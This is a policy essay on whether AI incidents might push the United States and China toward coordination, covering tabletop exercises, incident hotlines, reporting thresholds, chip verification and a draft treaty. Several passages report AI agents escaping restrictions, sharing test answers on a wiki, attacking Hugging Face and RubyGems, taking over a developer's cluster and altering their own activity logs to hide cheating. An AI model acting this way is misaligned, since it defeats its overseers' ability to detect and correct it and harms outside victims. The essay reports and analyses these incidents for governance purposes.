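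Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have reached. In all four runs, once the players knew that a rogue agent was the cause, they called cooperation with China vital and wished that a back channel for such a crisis already existed. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. One set of ideas for fighting the agent ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. China could easily mistake the use of such weapons for an attack on itself.

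These results support the idea that a shared threat can make American officials want to cooperate with China, provided they know that no state is behind it. But the players knew this only because it was in the script. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents were responsible, even though it could search its own records. American investigators looking into an agent on Chinese servers might take much longer, and the US government could order its ships towards Taiwan before they finished.

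Responses divide differently when the alarm comes from a rival's progress and nobody has been hurt. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then an American company claims to have reached it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found over six runs that players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' views of first-mover advantage also affected how much instability between the two countries they would risk. A sudden advance in AI therefore seems to strengthen people's existing views.

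In another RAND scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of this scenario with 119 people, making it one of the larger efforts of this kind. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of similar crises on senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

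### How little an exercise shows

Of the 50 players in "Robot Insurgency", 33 were analysts and only 17 had worked in government. One run consisted almost entirely of analysts, most of them junior. RAND chose many of the others because their jobs involved AI or because they had shown an interest in it, so they were more likely to find a rogue agent believable than a typical cabinet, whose members may be hearing of the idea for the first time.

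The players also risked nothing by cooperating. A president would have to offer China access to American laboratories, explain the concession on television and face an opponent who called it weakness, perhaps weeks before an election. Nobody played Xi, so the exercise could not show whether China would have answered the call. In the two real crises over aircraft and balloons, China refused contact at first.

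Some of the findings also follow from the design. The scenario left the attacker unknown in its first half, and the players then said that identifying the attacker mattered most. RAND changed some details between runs and had its own analysts identify the main themes from notes, so the four runs are not independent tests. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises are valuable for that purpose because they show which questions officials ask first and what they find they lack, but they cannot show how likely an American president would be to cooperate with China.

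### Polls and odds

Nobody seems to have published a formal survey or forecast of whether the United States and China would reach an agreement after an AI incident. The closest figures are informal estimates from the 2022 debate. A forecaster who posts as elifland gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would happen, 50% that people concerned about AI risk would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would make the difference between disaster and a good future. Multiplied together, these give about 0.7%. Larsen's three guesses, which depend mostly on AI researchers and how hard the technical problem is, multiply to at most 5.6%.

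Both forecasters wrote that they had worked quickly, and neither was estimating the chance of a treaty. Their estimates of the chance that a warning shot would occur at all differed by a factor of more than seven. Estimates of how the two governments would respond to one would probably vary even more.

Public opinion is only indirect evidence of how either government would respond. According to 80,000 Hours, a YouGov poll in September 2026 found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Surveys have usually found people in China much more positive about AI. A frightening incident might therefore put an American president under pressure that Xi would not feel, and Xi's government would have more control over what its citizens heard about the incident.

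### Incidents that stay hidden

Neither government can respond to an incident it does not know about. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki, which they used to exchange test answers and ways to escape their restrictions. Independent researchers published the evidence only in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

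In these cases, companies' ignorance of the incidents was at least as important as any commercial reasons they may have had for keeping quiet. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut out the last attackers, and only because other agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's own computer clusters. Anthropic found its three break-ins only after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

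An AI incident is much harder to keep secret when it has an outside victim. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he sometimes wondered what would have happened if his company had not disclosed it. The independent investigation did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster, and by mid-September nobody outside OpenAI had published an account of that intrusion. The public record therefore probably overrepresents incidents with outside victims, and a failure inside a military laboratory in either country would be the least likely to appear in it.

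Suppose that admitting an incident to a rival does a government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and compensation, and that being caught lying about it does 50. The government is then better off hiding the incident if the chance of discovery is below 20%. That chance would be very high for the Ohio hospitals, but it could be close to zero for an agent that damaged only the computers of the laboratory that built it. The other country's engineers may have the most to learn from those internal failures.

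Agents can also destroy evidence. During the Hugging Face attack, agents tried, with some success, to alter the records of their own activity because they expected the test's scoring system to catch them cheating. If an agent did this after breaking into a hospital in the other country, the break-in would look much like the work of a spy, and the company that built the agent might be unable to prove otherwise.

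### Getting used to AI incidents

Repeated incidents can make each new one seem normal. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several earlier events that might have served as warnings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the Chinese hacking group had automated 80–90% of its work with the company's tool. The report made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The breaches in Mexico exposed hundreds of millions of records and received little coverage. Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that Mythos could escape from its test environment.

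According to the essay, the July attack got more attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the companies said it mattered. This is plausible, but the attack also differed in substance, because the OpenAI agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw and hundreds of them had worked together. If the essay is right that the source of the news matters, Beijing would be more likely to take an American accident seriously if the American government announced it than if a small security firm did. That would require Washington to publicise a failure by its own industry.

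In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may persist. Officials who expect three serious incidents a year will learn little from the third. They may improve backups and insurance, which would reduce the harm from ordinary failures but would not address the race between the two countries.

But a long series of incidents can also wear down resistance to an agreement, as the collisions at sea did in the 1960s. People who handle AI failures, such as security staff at companies and in the two governments, could come to want rules long after the public has stopped paying attention. American and Soviet naval officers could compare what had happened because both navies were involved in the collisions, but American and Chinese security staff would first need to learn about each other's incidents.

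## What has to be ready before an incident?

A policy window may last a few months, but passing a reporting law or developing and testing a way to inspect data centres can take years. For an AI incident to lead the United States and China to coordinate on more than an incident channel, much of this work has to be done beforehand. Even the channel was unfinished on 19 November 2026, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

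### What should the channel carry?

NTN24's *Estados Unidos y China abren un canal para incidentes de IA* reported that officials discussed uncontrollable agents, cyberattacks and non-state groups in the September talks. Experts differ on what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would count under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's.

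A low threshold for sending alerts gives earlier warnings, but more of them turn out not to matter. Suppose failing to send a necessary alert does a government 20 units of harm, and sending any alert does 1 unit through lost staff time and embarrassment. The government should then send an alert whenever it sees more than a 5% chance that the other country needs it. If each alert also exposes a company's secrets, raising the harm to 10 units, the threshold rises to 50%. A channel that protects secrets better therefore allows earlier warnings. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts through tense periods also depends on how well it protects secrets.

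A first alert could be short, because the other country's engineers only need to know when the incident began, how to recognise the agent on their own networks, how to stop it and whom to call. They do not need the model's weights or the company's training methods. The hardest information to share is about a previously unknown software flaw that the agent is using. Hospitals need to know about the flaw to protect themselves, but an intelligence service could exploit it before they do. One solution would be to tell the software's maker everything about the flaw and tell the other government only how to block the attack.

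Triolo expects technical staff to run the channel, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Lawfare notes that an AI hotline could build on the hotline the two governments set up in 1998 and the military telephone link they added in 2008. It describes a scenario in which a third country's AI starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing have only minutes to act.

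In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings as well as a direct line between the governments. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The definitions need work because "AI" has meant anything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons in many US–China discussions, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* points out. Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the 1998 agreement on military consultation at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China declined to use that agreement after the 2001 collision, so it is better evidence that talks can survive than that they help in a crisis.

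### Companies have to tell their own governments

Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* points out that leading AI companies in the United States and China do not yet supply the information an incident channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but sets no duty or deadline for reporting them. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

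The US government would also struggle to assess the reports. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

Beijing has more power over its companies but divides that power among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning agency and others. Many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene version of the same article. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, so Beijing may be starting to build the expertise it lacks.

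A reporting duty would not be enough by itself, since OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it ended. A useful law would also make companies monitor their agents and keep records that the agents cannot alter.

### Which incidents should trigger a report?

Existing rules use very different thresholds.

| Rule | Examples of what triggers a report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls |
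| EU AI Act | Mostly harm that has already happened, such as serious harm to a person's health |
| DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures in finance | Measures such as 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' disruption or over €100,000 lost |
| International Health Regulations | Any case of smallpox or SARS |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on such rules to build a test with eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the field, as it often does for the military. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: the developer's loss of control, theft of model weights, and AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For other incidents, the assessor looks for a common cause with earlier ones, rates the harm from 1 to 5, and asks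 whether it crosses borders and can be undone. Harm of level 4 or 5 that spreads across borders also leads to escalation. A near miss that reveals a fault in other systems leads to an alert.

They applied the test to ten incidents, most of them documented in a public database, then varied the details to see when the result changed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | Spying by a Chinese-linked group with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian poisoning of AI training data |
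| Alert: share information or offer help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and less well for many small harms. At the peak, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made about 6,700 sexual images of people an hour without their consent, but each image might rate only level 2 or 3. Gomez and colleagues therefore assessed the images together. They report that the total passed the severity test but reached only level 3 in every category on a quantified scale, so the result seems to have depended on judgement. They concede that other assessors might decide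 differently. Because there were no independently established answers for the ten cases, they show where the criteria break down but not how often the criteria would be right.

The test also raises two problems for a hotline between rivals. In the spying case, Washington would have to ask for Beijing's help against hackers it suspects Beijing employs. And if the two governments excluded military systems, the test would rule out a false missile alarm at a command centre, which might be the incident they most need to discuss.

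Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the design because officials can rarely establish it quickly, and because health rules require notification whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This choice suits rivals well, since Washington could warn Beijing about a spreading agent before either side had decided whether it was an attack.

They also found that developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard, but have the least incentive to report it. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory. It also supports triggers that apply before anyone is hurt, since a company whose model weights are stolen may never learn what the thief did with them.

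### Checking a limit on development

Rules of conduct and limits on development need more than a hotline. The table combines methods from Scher and Thiergart with some from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
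| Inspectors and cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Requires access | Could start now |
| Satellite and heat images | Data centres with over 10,000 advanced chips | Misses small sites | Available |
| Sales records | Chips that a buyer did not declare | Smugglers keep few records | Available |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | People may be afraid to talk | Available |
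| Location checks on chips | A chip that has moved abroad | A thief could copy the chip's secret key | Needs more secure chips |
| Limits on data links | Chips joining a large training run | Requires access to install | Small changes to existing technology |
| Re-running declared work | False entries in a site's records | Needs computers both sides trust | Not ready |
| Secure processors beside chips | Work that differs from what was declared | Must resist tampering by a state | Estimated in 2024 at under two years for one version |

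A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be less than about 300 kilometres from the server.

Limits on data links could restrict training while still letting people use models, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are small. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run.

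Some methods look much weaker. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell what a chip is doing from its power use alone if a state were trying to hide it. Each country could also test the other's models inside secure hardware, but existing chips may not be secure against a determined government, and the tests are immature. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), researchers had still not taken chip monitoring beyond prototypes and demonstrations by 2026.

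Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. A deal reached soon after an incident would therefore have to depend mostly on foreign inspectors, the option Beijing would find hardest to accept. If engineers finished the secure processors before an incident, the two governments could demand less access from each other.

### A treaty text written in advance

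Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted an agreement in advance, accepting that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI development towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

The main limit is on the number of calculations in a training run. Parties would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 advanced H100-type chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at half their rated speed, 16 such chips would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations but only about two weeks to reach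 10²².

More efficient methods would make these limits less effective. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year for the same result, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 1 after three. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. Compliance with that ban would be very difficult to check, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe banning research as normally a bad idea.

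They also outline how governments might build up to the agreement, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. Washington and Beijing promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year and announce large training runs beforehand.
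3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world develops it under continuing safeguards.

The incident channel of 2026 belongs to the second stage, but there is no public sign that the two governments have made the first stage's promise on cyberattacks. That promise could be a realistic next step, because banning one kind of attack does not require either government to open its laboratories.

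The draft also sets deadlines for answering questions about compliance. A government must acknowledge the other's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose Hugging Face had been Chinese and Beijing had asked about the attack when the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, one day before Washington's explanation would have been due. Such deadlines might be short enough to prevent a wrong accusation, but they are far too long to stop an agent, since the attack had already ended on 13 July.

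The most troubling article allows countries to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. Other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. But after an ambiguous accident, the article could give one nuclear power a legal argument for striking another. Negotiators could use the early stages without this article.

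### Could governments wait too long?

Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 ways this could happen and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Chips could spread to too many places to track. Training could become so efficient, or so easy to divide among small sites, that limits on large data centres would no longer work. Societies could come to depend on AI, and companies could gain enough influence to block restrictions. A war between the United States and China could end their diplomacy.

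The most important change would come when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Until then, inspectors could watch large training runs, but afterwards they might have to watch small clusters everywhere, because training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but a handful of chips could run it. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, the size of an ordinary computer drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

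Barnett's argument is a serious problem for anyone hoping that an incident will produce an agreement. An incident frightening enough to change both governments' minds might come from a model that already exists, and in that case a limit on training would no longer be enough. An earlier incident involving a weaker model would leave more options but frighten fewer people.

The weakness of the argument is that nobody can say when it will be too late. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, so his conclusion that governments should act early would apply in almost any year. He is also considering governments that want very strong assurance, whereas those that only wanted to slow development somewhat could tolerate some hidden chips. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the best chips. The time left to act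 may be shrinking, but the evidence does not show how fast.

### Is it wise to count on a crisis?

A crisis might lead to a bad agreement. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits that would help rivals catch up, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The convention supports this concern, since the Soviet Union broke it and no inspectors could prove it. But this is a reason to have verification ready, because a limit that inspectors can check in both countries would bind China as well. A hasty AI agreement might leave out whatever was hardest to check, as the 1963 test ban did, and still ease public pressure for anything stronger.

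A channel might also go unanswered. China refused contact in 2001 and 2023, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that mistrust, competition and the lack of a role for companies have raised doubts about the new system. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular contact between engineers could help, as could monthly test calls, since a missed call would reveal a problem while little was at stake. None of this can force Beijing to answer, but the channel is still worth having because it takes little to maintain.

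Beijing could mistake preparation for a trap, and some of Barnett's advice would make that more likely. He wants governments to keep chip production concentrated and to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Chinese officials would see this as the export controls they already resent. Preparations that place the same demands on both countries are less likely to backfire. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests starting with methods for testing models for extreme risks. It reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, with results that an Anthropic co-founder considered similar to his company's. A laboratory can explain how it tests for help with biological weapons without revealing what its best model can do. Xiao (2026) has urged both governments to move quickly, so at least some Chinese experts would welcome this.

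The last objection, that people should not have to die before governments act, is correct. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said of military AI that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. People hope a crisis will bring coordination because ordinary diplomacy has produced so little. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. But each government can do much of the preparation without the other's consent.

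### Preparations worth having anyway

| Preparation | Use if no incident comes | Needs the other government? |
|---|---|---|
| Company duty to report | Regulators and competitors learn about faults sooner | No |
| Government testing staff | Officials can check companies' claims | No |
| Better protection of model weights | Fewer thefts by criminals and spies | No |
| Research on chip monitoring | Helps to enforce existing export rules | No |
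| Shared definitions and test calls | Fewer misunderstandings about ordinary cyberattacks | Yes |
| Draft treaty text | Little, but it costs almost nothing | No |

Research bans and the forced relocation of privately owned chips do not belong on this list, because they would impose large costs immediately and make sense only as part of an agreement that binds both countries.

Reporting and testing should come first, because every higher level of coordination depends on them and they would improve safety even if China never cooperated. Raising the American testing centre's budget to the British level would cost about $75 million a year, roughly 0.01% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.
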